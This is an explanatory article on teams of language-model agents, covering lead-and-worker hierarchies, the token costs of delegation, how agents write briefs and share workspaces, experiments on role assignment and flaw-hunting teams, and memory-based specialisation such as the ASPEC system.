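# Hierarchical teams of language-model agents that specialise over time: design, evaluation and failure modes

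## Agents, hierarchies and specialists: the basic terms

In a common design for a team of language-model agents, a lead agent splits a task, hands the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Developers often build every agent on the same model, so the workers start as generalists: none has instructions, tools, memory or training that suit it to one kind of task more than its teammates. Over many tasks, they may come to do different kinds of work. A specialist is an agent that does a different job from its teammates and that its designers intend to be better at that job, though only a test can show whether it is. Research on these teams focuses on whether generalists become specialists, whether the change improves the work, what resources it takes and how it fails.

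### Agents, context and the price of reading

A language model takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as a web search or a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as the sum of model and harness.

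A model's context is everything it has before it at a given moment, including instructions, messages, tool results and retrieved notes. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a maximum context size, called its context window. Providers charge by the token. In late 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for the company's most capable generally available model. Cache reads, which reuse tokens the provider has already processed and stored, cost $0.20 per million.

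Because the harness sends the context again at every step, the total number of tokens an agent reads grows quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the context holds 50,000 tokens after 50 steps, but the agent has read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1,275,000. Five workers that take ten steps each read 275,000 in total. Real tasks can run much longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, on a set of software-repair tasks. At Fable 5.2's rates, 8 million tokens would cost $64 as fresh input or $1.60 as cache reads.

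Splitting the work may not produce the saving in that example, because workers also write reports, repeat one another's reading and often search more widely. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the token use of Anthropic's multi-agent research product at 3.75 times that of a single agent.

The better reason to split work between agents is quality. As a context grows, models gradually become less accurate at recalling its contents, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic traces this to two causes. Models relate every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and their training data contains more short texts than long ones. A lead agent can reduce the problem by delegating to a worker that starts with an empty context. The worker may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, and only the summary enters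 the lead agent's context.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, observed this in four open models with windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. On hard web-search questions, the agents often stopped long before the window was full, with either no answer or a wrong answer they had marked as uncertain. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended that way, and prompting it to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%. Letting the agent delegate subtasks to fresh sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on the same benchmark from 35% to 54%, while more than doubling its tool calls. GLM-4.7 gained less. Averaged over three benchmarks, delegation did better than no remedy but ranked last among the seven remedies the group tried on that model.

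Context length may not be the only problem, though. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared ordinary runs with runs whose context was compressed or padded with extra text, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Padding did not steepen the decline over longer tasks, and compression made it worse. The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline. If so, a fresh context helps most when a worker's part doesn't depend on the others, and much less when each part needs the details of the one before.

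### Five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as a set of agents, the environment they act in, a communication pattern that fixes which agents may exchange messages, and an orchestration policy. The policy covers how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether a lead agent may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Each agent has a model, a range of tool actions, a memory, and a rule that chooses its next action based on the history.

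Changing the communication pattern and the policy gives five standard arrangements, and one task can illustrate them all. An investor asks whether a planned merger will go through. The answer depends on the regulators, the companies' official filings and how well the two businesses fit. News stories could mislead an agent, because they give the price as $2 billion while a recent filing gives $1.8 billion.

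A single agent works through news, filings and operations one after another. If it reaches the filing, both prices are in the same context and it can notice the conflict. In the finance tasks Kim and colleagues examined, single agents tended to move from source to source without covering enough material.

Independent agents receive the same question at the same time and do not communicate with each other. An aggregator then joins their answers. In Kim and colleagues' version, the aggregator only concatenates the answers without comparing them, so if two agents report different prices, both can appear in the final report.

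In a team with a lead agent and workers, the lead assigns regulators and news to one worker, filings to a second and operations to a third. If the workers return two different prices, the lead can ask the filings worker to check in a second round. Because all messages pass through the lead, it is both a checkpoint and a bottleneck.

Peers have no lead. The three agents send their findings to one another and revise over several rounds until they agree. The agent that read the filing can directly correct the one that read the news, but no agent is assigned to judge the result, and the group may settle on the wrong price.

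A lead agent with peer links combines the last two. The lead still assigns the parts and writes the answer, but the news and filings workers agree on the price between themselves and report one figure.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Approximate model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | *k* |
| Independent agents with an aggregator | each agent with the aggregator | *nk* + 1 |
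| Lead agent with workers | the lead with each worker | *rnk* + *r* |
| Peers | every agent with every other | *dnk* + 1 |
| Lead agent plus peer links | the lead with each worker, and some workers with each other | *rnk* + *r* + *p* |

Here *k* is the number of steps each agent takes, *n* the number of agents (not counting any lead), *r* the number of rounds the lead runs, *d* the number of discussion rounds and *p* the number of rounds of direct exchange between workers. With three agents, ten steps each, two rounds and one peer exchange, the counts are 10, 31, 62, 61 and 63. These counts don't show most of the difference in practice. Kim and colleagues measured 58% more work than a single agent for independent agents and 515% more for a lead with peer links.

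Some tasks cannot be usefully divided among agents. In a Minecraft planning test from the same study, a single agent crafted a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team under a lead agent split this work among a recipe researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, but only the crafter had anything useful to do.

In a hierarchy of agents, assignments pass down and results pass up through two or more layers. The smallest hierarchy is a lead agent with workers. The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a taller one, in which a top agent assigns work to manager agents and each manager directs its own workers. Hierarchies also differ in what the lead does. In the two-layer system of *ODSA* (2026), the lead agent keeps one running conversation and never attempts the problem. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model and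 sees only the problem and its assignment. These workers stay generalists however long the team runs, because anything they learn is lost when the call ends.

In a simpler, related design called router-worker, a central agent only chooses which specialised worker gets a request. Choosing who receives a task is called routing. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), router-worker and lead-with-workers designs are the most common among systems deployed on one framework platform.

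### Where a speciality can be kept

To find out where an agent's speciality sits, ask what a developer would have to copy to make a second agent just like it.

An agent can be made a specialist with just a role prompt and a set of tools. The role prompt defines the agent's job and what it must leave to others. An agent assigned to filings might have access to a database of filings that its teammates lack. Tools and output formats constrain an agent more tightly than instructions do. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran a version of a planning agent whose output format had no field for a final answer, so it could not take over the solver's job regardless of its prompt.

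A speciality can also be stored in memory. After working on a few mergers, the filings worker may have recorded in its notes that amended filings override press reports, and the harness adds that note to the worker's context when a similar task arrives. Another agent given the same notes has the same advantage.

The third place is outside the agent, in the record that a router or lead agent consults. If agent 2 has the best score on filings after twenty tasks, the next filing goes to agent 2. Copying agent 2 would not copy this specialisation unless its entry in the record were copied too. Two identical agents can get different scores by luck, and a router that assigns work by score will give them different work from then on, even though they are equally skilled.

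Finally, agents can specialise through their weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. These teams usually share one large model and train a small adapter, an extra set of weights, for each agent. In *Cleanup*, a game in which agents must clean a river and can eat apples, *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gave each of seven agents its own adapter and no role label. Three came to eat about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. Separate adapters may take time to become useful. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a searching agent and an answering agent did slightly better with a shared adapter early in training, and better with their own adapters later.

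Agents can specialise at two levels. In context-level specialisation, they share the same weights and differ only in instructions, tools, memory or history, while in weight-level specialisation their trained parameters differ. Developers can quickly undo context-level specialisation by deleting text, but to undo weight-level specialisation they must swap or retrain an adapter.

A job title alone belongs to the weakest form of the first level. *ChatDev* (2023), an early system that simulated a software company, defined its "Chief Executive Officer" with a one-paragraph prompt, reproduced in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025). According to the prompt, the model's duties include being "an active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues". The prompt gives the model no tools, experience or business knowledge that it would lack under another title. A title also does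 not guarantee a division of labour, since a model may solve the whole problem in every role.

Role text can still change behaviour. When Yang and colleagues deleted it from a planner, a solver and a reviewer, the three agents largely stopped dividing the work, though their first answers were no less accurate. Role text can also give an agent a power rather than a skill. In the same study, the team could not submit an answer and learn whether it was right until the reviewer approved it.

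### From fixed job titles to learned roles

The first well-known teams copied the organisation chart of a software firm. *ChatDev*, from July 2023, moved through design, coding and testing in order, and in each subtask one agent gave instructions and another carried them out. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists ChatDev's seven roles, which run from chief executive to tester. *MetaGPT*, from August 2023, turned the written procedures of human companies into a production line. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which reran the original MetaGPT code, a product manager writes requirements, an architect writes a design, a project manager writes a task list, an engineer writes the files and a fifth agent tests them. The order never changed, and files went where the architect's early design put them, even if the task expected them elsewhere.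 The 2023 scores of both systems are too old to be evidence about present models. Van Duijn and colleagues show ChatDev running on ChatGPT-3.5, and they caution that a gain over a single agent can come from the collaboration, from the prompts written for the roles or simply from the extra computing that several agents use.

Researchers then had models design the agent systems. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier designs and proposes a new one, which the system tests and adds to the archive with its score. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) identifies the same loop in two other systems, AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong. Other researchers trained a model to generate a new team for each question. More recent work also leaves the roles open. One of the teams in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) draws on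 a pool of five roles and may repeat some and skip others, depending on the task. *ExRole* (2026) extracts roles from records of past team runs, then uses each role to set an agent's prompt and the parts of a shared adapter that the agent uses. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that hand-written roles would fade as laboratories trained models to create and coordinate copies of themselves. By late 2026 Anthropic was marketing Claude Fable 5.2 as its strongest lead agent. In the company's tests, it ran engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of workers, in some cases more than a thousand.

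## How a lead agent divides and collects work, and how teams manage without one

A lead agent splits a task, writes a brief for each part, starts the workers, waits for them, reads and checks their reports, and then either hands out more work or combines what it has. Some information is lost at almost every step, which causes most of the common failures.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how a lead agent divides and collects work in the 2025 version of Claude's research feature. The lead plans how to approach a user's question and saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts off anything past 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, each with its own context and search tools. The workers search, assess what they find, search again and return their findings. If the findings leave gaps, the lead starts more workers. A separate citation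 agent then compares the report with the documents and attaches sources to the claims.

### Splitting the task

A task is often best left to a single agent. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 workers for simple queries, so Anthropic added rules to the lead's prompt that scale the number of agents and tool calls to the task: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

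GitHub had the same problem with Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. The main agent sometimes gave a worker a narrow job that it could have quickly done itself, and the worker repeated searches of the code that the main agent had already done. GitHub made the main agent more selective about delegating and tested the change on live users. Tool failures per session fell by 23%, 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 5%, and GitHub's quality measures, which it doesn't name, did not get worse.

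A lead that does split the task must decide how to divide it. It could copy a human firm and use separate agents to plan, write, test and review code, much as ChatDev and MetaGPT did. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises against this because a tester that did not write the code does not have the reasons behind it, and a reviewer never sees the failed attempts. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

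Anthropic advises dividing work where the parts need different information. For example, one agent should write both a feature and its tests, while two agents can separately research the Asian and European markets. If that is right, workers should specialise in a subject or one part of a codebase rather than in a stage of the work.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), a software engineer's account of a single session, describes a poor division of work among four workers changing one program at the same time. Two of them had different tasks and different files, but both tasks concerned the same part of the program, so each worker first had to read the same surrounding code and learn the same testing conventions. Garg concluded that tasks which need the same understanding should stay with one agent.

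### Writing the briefs

A worker starts with an empty context, so nearly everything it gets from the lead is in the brief. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a new team member loads the project's standing instructions and tools and receives the lead's brief. It does not receive the lead's conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A constraint the user mentioned half an hour earlier reaches the worker only if the lead wrote it down. Garg found a similar gap with skills, which are files of instructions that a session loads for a certain kind of work. Garg had assumed that the workers would get the skills active in the lead's session, but they did not.

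Short briefs can lead workers to duplicate each other's work. Anthropic at first let the lead agent in its research system give short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. GitHub's similar list includes what the lead agent already knows, so the worker doesn't have to find it again.

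A lead agent can easily leave a task's boundaries out of a brief because they concern another worker's task. In the merger example from the previous section, a good brief would tell the filings worker to find the current price and conditions, with a date and a document for each figure, and that another worker is covering the regulators. Otherwise, the filings worker cannot know that its search for regulatory filings repeats the other worker's.

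### Starting the workers and waiting

The research system starts three to five workers at once, and each worker can call three or more tools at once. Anthropic reports that this cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with searching one source after another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) notes that workers run in sequence unless a developer arranges for them to run in parallel, in which case the team uses extra tokens without finishing sooner.

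Workers can damage one another's work only if they write as well as read. In Garg's session, one worker ran a command that temporarily shelves every uncommitted change in a repository while other workers were still editing files there, though nothing broke that time.

In the 2025 research system, the lead waited for a whole batch of workers to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a worker that was making a mistake, the workers couldn't warn each other, and one slow search delayed the entire team. Claude Code's lead doesn't have to wait, but it sometimes starts on the workers' tasks itself or decides that the team has finished while tasks are still open.

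Checking on progress can also use many tokens. When Garg's lead agent checked on its workers, the tool it used copied a worker's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the lead's own context. A second check did the same. The lead then carried both transcripts through every later step, which undid the separation of contexts that was the reason for delegating. The lead estimated that these checks had used more tokens than all the duplicated reading by its workers, but Garg had no token counts to confirm it.

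### Checking and combining the reports

A short report takes up less of the lead agent's context window, but the worker must choose what to leave out without knowing what will matter later.

Relying on the lead to pass information between workers causes the most trouble when one worker's finding changes another's task. Suppose several workers review a program and the security worker finds a flaw in how it checks passwords. If the flaw affects the architecture worker's analysis, the lead has to notice and tell that worker. Details get lost over several handoffs, which Anthropic compares to a game of telephone. Its remedy is for workers to save their full output to a file and send the lead only a reference to it, so that the lead or any other agent can open the original. This works well for code, reports and charts, though an agent still has to decide to open the file.

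A lead may also accept a report without checking it. One safeguard is a verifier, an agent whose only job is to test the result. Unlike a tester that works on half-finished code, a verifier needs only the finished product and a list of criteria, not the history of the work. If its only instruction is to "check whether this is good", it will approve almost anything. Even with better criteria, it may approve the work after one or two tests pass. Anthropic recommends that the prompt tell the verifier to run the complete test suite and try inputs that should fail. It also recommends limiting the number of rounds, because a worker that cannot fix a problem may go back and forth with the verifier indefinitely.

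A team's design can include a review that never happens. In Claude Code, a team member can send the lead a plan for approval before changing any files, but the program approves the plan as soon as it arrives, and the lead never reviews it.

After the workers report back, the lead either assigns more work or writes the answer. It can continue the search for too long. Early agents in the research system kept looking for sources that did not exist. If the lead stops too soon, it leaves gaps that no worker can see, because each has only its own part of the question.

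### What the research system gained

In Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One question asked for every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

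The gain required far more tokens, with single agents using about four times as many as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. According to Anthropic's later guidance, a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task.

Anthropic's own analysis suggests that the improvement came more from using more tokens than from dividing the work. On the BrowseComp benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The team and the single agent did not have equal budgets, so the 90.2% improvement cannot be used to separate the two effects.

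However, a single agent may not be able to make good use of four times as many tokens because of context rot, while a team of workers with fresh contexts may. Only a comparison with matched token budgets could show how far that is true. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, though both models have long been superseded.

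The design suited the research task because the parts of the task were independent. Anthropic judged in 2025 that most coding tasks had fewer independent parts, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time.

### Workers that stay and workers that leave

The lead in the research system uses a worker like a tool, sending it a prompt and getting one answer back. The worker then ends, so, as in *ODSA*, nothing it learned carries over to the next job. Claude Code can also replace the lead's judgement with a script that holds the plan, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow.

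In an *agent team*, by contrast, a lead starts several agents that remain available across many assignments. Anthropic's example is a company moving a large codebase from one software framework to another. Each teammate takes over one service and gradually learns its dependencies, tests and settings. Anthropic says that this familiarity improves performance over time, but its account of coordination patterns includes no measurements. Keeping each agent on the same service is one of the simplest ways for initially identical generalists to specialise.

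In Claude Code, the lead puts tasks on a shared list, where each is pending, in progress or completed. No teammate can claim a task until any tasks it depends on are complete. The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate, or a teammate that has finished its work can take the next available task. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task. Teammates can also message one another without going through the lead. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, with five or six tasks each.

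Because teammates can choose their own tasks, the lead doesn't fully control who gains experience in what. A teammate that happens to take two database tasks in a row will know more about the database than the others. But tasks on the list go to whichever teammate is free, so the third database task may well go to a different one.

In Claude Code's agent teams, teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. Two teammates that edit the same file may overwrite each other's changes, so Anthropic advises giving each its own set of files. Teammates also work independently for long stretches, so they may not notice that their results conflict. Agent teams are still experimental and are off by default.

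### Sharing a workspace

Agents can also coordinate without a lead by reading from and writing to a shared database, folder or document. Each agent can see the others' findings immediately, and the team can continue if any one agent fails. But no agent is responsible for preventing duplicate work or deciding when to finish. Anthropic describes a loop in which two agents keep responding to each other, using tokens without making progress. It recommends a stopping condition, such as a time limit, a rule that ends the work after several rounds with nothing new, or an agent that decides when the answer is good enough.

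A message bus is a design partway between a shared workspace and a lead agent. Agents subscribe to the topics they handle, and a router delivers matching messages to them. A security team might use a message bus to send alerts about suspicious network activity to one agent and alerts about stolen passwords to another. New kinds of specialist are easy to add, but if the router misclassifies a message, the right agent never receives it and the system reports no error.

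*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large project from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 shared a workspace and wrote a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the project without a lead agent or any way for the agents to send messages. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. After each task, the agent's session ended and a new one began, so only the code and the written notes carried over.

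This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could choose a different failure. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection. Each agent then faced bugs in different files.

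In almost 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor, although it relied on GCC for one stage on x86. The team had no lead agent, but Carlini did some of the organising. Carlini's redesigned test divided up the kernel, which a lead agent would otherwise have had to do. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

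### Comparing four ways to assign roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested more directly whether teams need a lead agent. The study gave teams the same tasks under four coordination protocols, which differ mainly in what an agent can see before it starts.

| Protocol | What an agent sees first | Model calls for *n* agents | Quality: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Quality: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
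|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | the role that a lead agent assigned to it | *n* + 1 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | the finished work of every agent before it | *n* | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | the roles that the other agents intend to take | 2*n* | 0.510 | no figure |
| Shared | the roles that agents took on earlier tasks | *n* | 0.503 | no figure |

In the Sequential protocol, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads what the others have done, then chooses a role and contributes, or sits out if it has nothing to add. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team picks players knowing which ones have already been taken. In the Broadcast and Shared protocols, agents choose roles at the same time, so several may choose the same one.

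The 16-agent comparison used 120 synthetic business tasks per model. The tasks covered at least three fields and had steps that depended on each other, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. GPT-5.4 gave each answer one to four marks for each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Quality is the total divided by 16, so Sequential's 0.875 is 14 marks and Coordinator's 0.767 is a little over 12. Sequential also scored higher than Coordinator with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713).

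Dochkina concludes that neither a boss nor complete freedom is best, and that developers should give agents a mission and a protocol instead of roles. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its Coordinator carries out only the first half of the delegation cycle. The lead makes one call to assign roles, and the others then work in parallel without seeing one another's results. The lead has no calls left to read the reports, notice a conflict or assign more work. Sequential agents choose their own roles and can also read finished work, unlike Coordinator's workers. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, and reading the earlier work may account for most of the gain. So the result counts against a lead that plans once and never reviews the work, but doesn't show how a lead with a second round would do.

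However, 16 agents working one after another under Sequential take much longer than 16 working in parallel. They may also use more tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.026 quality points per thousand tokens under Coordinator and about 0.018 under Sequential.

The scores need some caution because a language model gave all of them and no human graded the answers. Using the same judge for both protocols means that neither gets a stricter marker, but the judge could still prefer the kind of answer one protocol produces. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may favour longer answers. Sequential agents build on what they have read, so their answers may well be longer and more coherent, and coherence is a quarter of the score.

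Another result from the study makes the scores look less reliable. When 32 agents worked in fixed arrangements, the small model GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.689. Dochkina's explanation is that imposed structure holds strong models back, but a problem with the scoring or the software could produce the same odd ranking. Some models also completed fewer tasks because they reached their providers' usage limits. Sequential's advantage appeared on three models and is too large to be chance, but it is still unknown whether a manager who read the plans would prefer the ones Sequential produced.

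### When agents choose their own roles

Dochkina also found that weaker models may need more structure. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their own roles and 0.574 when roles were fixed, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's 0.8%. Dochkina infers that agents need a certain level of ability to organise themselves, including the ability to recognise when they have nothing to contribute.

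This evidence for a threshold is weak. Claude's advantage is only a third of a mark out of 16. GLM-5 did worse when its agents chose freely, but it still did better under Sequential than with a lead agent, as did GPT-4.1-mini in the eight-agent pilot. Reading finished work may make free choice safe for a weaker model, but the study did not test that.

Its findings on how long roles last matter more for specialisation. Agents that chose their own roles hardly ever kept them. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names during the study, and 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 in ten tasks. Some of those names probably describe the same job, but Dochkina's index of role stability was also close to zero. The agents specialised within each task, then divided the work afresh for the next.

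Other runs gave each agent a skill profile that the system updated and used to assign work. In these runs, the index was 0.750 with four agents and 0.906 with 64. The paper also reports that 75% and 91% of roles were unique at the same two team sizes, so it is unclear whether the index measures agents keeping the same role over time or having different roles from one another. The general contrast is still expected, because agents with the same weights and no record of past work have nothing to make them different when the next task arrives.

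### Forty-five agents hunting for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported that identical agents did become different. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched a part of the code chosen in advance.

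Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team with the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Agents in the team built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw without being assigned to them.

The team found nearly thirteen times as many flaws as the independent agents, but only about three times as many per token. It used 27 million tokens and found about 9.9 flaws per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found 3.2 per million. Anthropic also told the independent agents to look in each project's core folders, while the team could look anywhere, and about half of the team's flaws came from outside the core. Counting only those inside leaves roughly 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on that basis.

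The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. Its main advantage may have been the freedom to look where flaws were easy to find.

Anthropic doesn't measure the specialisation or test whether it helped. To test this, it would need a third group of 45 agents with the same token budget and freedom to search, but no forum. If that group found almost as many flaws, specialising together would have added little. The model also mattered, as a team of the same design running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

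Flaw hunting is also a forgiving test of teamwork, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work.

### Naming a CEO for a game studio

Anthropic's second experiment required agents to depend on each other. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts. The first told agents to form teams and work together. The second specified which teams to form, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. The third named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

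The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds too fast or too slow for a human player. That limits what the result shows about lead agents, since even a good CEO might not have made the games good if the models could not judge them. Like ChatDev's chief executive, the CEO had no tools or information that the other agents lacked, as far as Anthropic describes the setup.

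Results varied much more between models than between prompts. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, with each file weighted by the share the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another would score 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A score of zero means that the agent never worked on a file with anyone else.

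Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated worst. In the 80-agent runs, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few. Their agents often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned their changes, and the merged share fell steeply as the teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because their agents avoided one another, with the typical agent writing almost all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high code sharing.

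An agent may keep to its own files only to avoid conflicts, so file ownership doesn't prove specialisation. An agent can own the combat code without being any better at writing it than the other agents. Anthropic's published merge and sharing figures are averages over all three prompts, so they cannot show whether a CEO helped agents merge more of their work, even if it did not improve the game.

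## Specialising through memory

An agent whose weights never change can still specialise if it keeps notes on its work and reads the relevant ones before each new task. After the agent attempts a task and gets feedback, such as a failed test or a correction from the user, the same model rereads the attempt and writes a short note about what worked or went wrong. The harness stores this note, then finds it and adds it to the agent's context when a similar task arrives. The harness can judge similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

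In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish episodic memory, which holds records of particular attempts, from procedural memory, which holds reusable routines. In the loop they describe, agents collect episodes and then reflect on them to extract general facts and skills.

Suppose that the filings worker from the merger example reported the wrong price, and the lead agent told it so. It might write this note (an invented one):

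> My task was to find the agreed price of an announced merger. I reported $2 billion from the first filing and missed an amendment, filed five weeks later, that cut the price to $1.8 billion. Next time I should list every filing on the deal by date, open the newest amendment first, and give its date next to the price.

A month later the lead asks the same worker about a merger of two shipping companies. Because of the note, the worker starts by listing the filings by date, whereas otherwise it would probably search for the companies' names and open the original agreement, as it did before. The worker is a specialist only because the note is in its own store. If the whole team shared one store, every agent might improve but none would specialise.

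Agents don't always use the notes they retrieve. In the hardest tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved notes containing the correct, up-to-date value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

### How ASPEC creates and trains specialists

*Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPEC, a system that designs its own specialists and then gives them practice. It begins with seven general-purpose methods, such as reasoning step by step, taking a majority vote over five answers, or having three copies of the model debate. Each specialist combines one of these methods with an identity (such as "an expert physicist"), a list of working principles and a private memory.

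A language model called the Architect designs the specialists while working through training questions. It sees the question, the current team, the available agents and the ten most recent results, and it can take four actions:

- Create a specialist. ASPEC drafts several versions of the identity and principles, and a judge model picks among them.
- Cross two specialists. The child's prompt merges the parents' prompts, and the child replaces them in the pool.
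- Delete a specialist.
- Choose a team to answer the question.

In one example, the Architect created a quantum-mechanics specialist for a question about wave functions. Because recent questions had also covered astrophysics, it crossed the new agent with an astrophysics specialist to make a theoretical physicist. If the pool grows beyond ten specialists, the Architect must cross or delete some before it can create more.

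ASPEC then keeps up to five specialists, chosen for both performance and variety. It sorts the candidates into groups with similar descriptions and looks for the set *S* with the highest value of

Σ (average score of each specialist in *S*) + Σ (best score in *S* from each group).

Suppose ASPEC has to fill two places from three candidates: two physics specialists scoring 0.70 and 0.68, and a chemist scoring 0.60. The two physicists' scores sum to 1.38, and the best score in their one group adds 0.70, for a total of 2.08. The scores of the better physicist and the chemist sum to only 1.30, but each is the best in its group, which adds another 1.30 for a total of 2.60. ASPEC would choose the mixed pair. The formula in Vu and colleagues' paper takes the first sum over all the candidates instead of the chosen set, which is probably a slip, because that sum would be the same for every choice.

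In the practice phase, the Architect can only choose teams. After each question, every specialist that took part reflects on the result and writes to its own memory. Some of the physics specialist's notes are textbook advice that the model probably knew already, such as normalising a wave function before calculating an expectation value. After a question whose figures implied that a wave would grow stronger when it should fade, the specialist also wrote a note to check whether the given numbers are physically possible before solving a problem.

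### Keeping the team or redesigning it

Running the Architect for every question is expensive, so a small neural network called the controller decides whether to keep the current team or ask for a new one. Its input is an embedding of the question and a weighted average of the embeddings of the team's members. Vu and colleagues define the best team for a question as the one with the highest expected value of

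*U* − *λC* + *V*

where *U* is the quality of the answer, *C* is the cost of the model calls, *λ* sets how much quality a dollar is worth, and *V* is the expected value of having this team for later questions.

Suppose team A answers 62% of questions correctly at $0.002 each, and team B answers 64% at $0.006. If we leave out *V*, a *λ* of 10 gives A a value of 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60 and B a value of 0.64 − 0.06 = 0.58, so A is better. A *λ* of 2 gives A 0.616 and B 0.628, so B is better.

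The formula describes a goal, but the Architect doesn't calculate the formula. The Architect is a language model prompted to produce a team that works well now and on future questions. The controller, however, learns from a reward that subtracts cost. The reward also favours keeping a team that matches the question and replacing one that does not.

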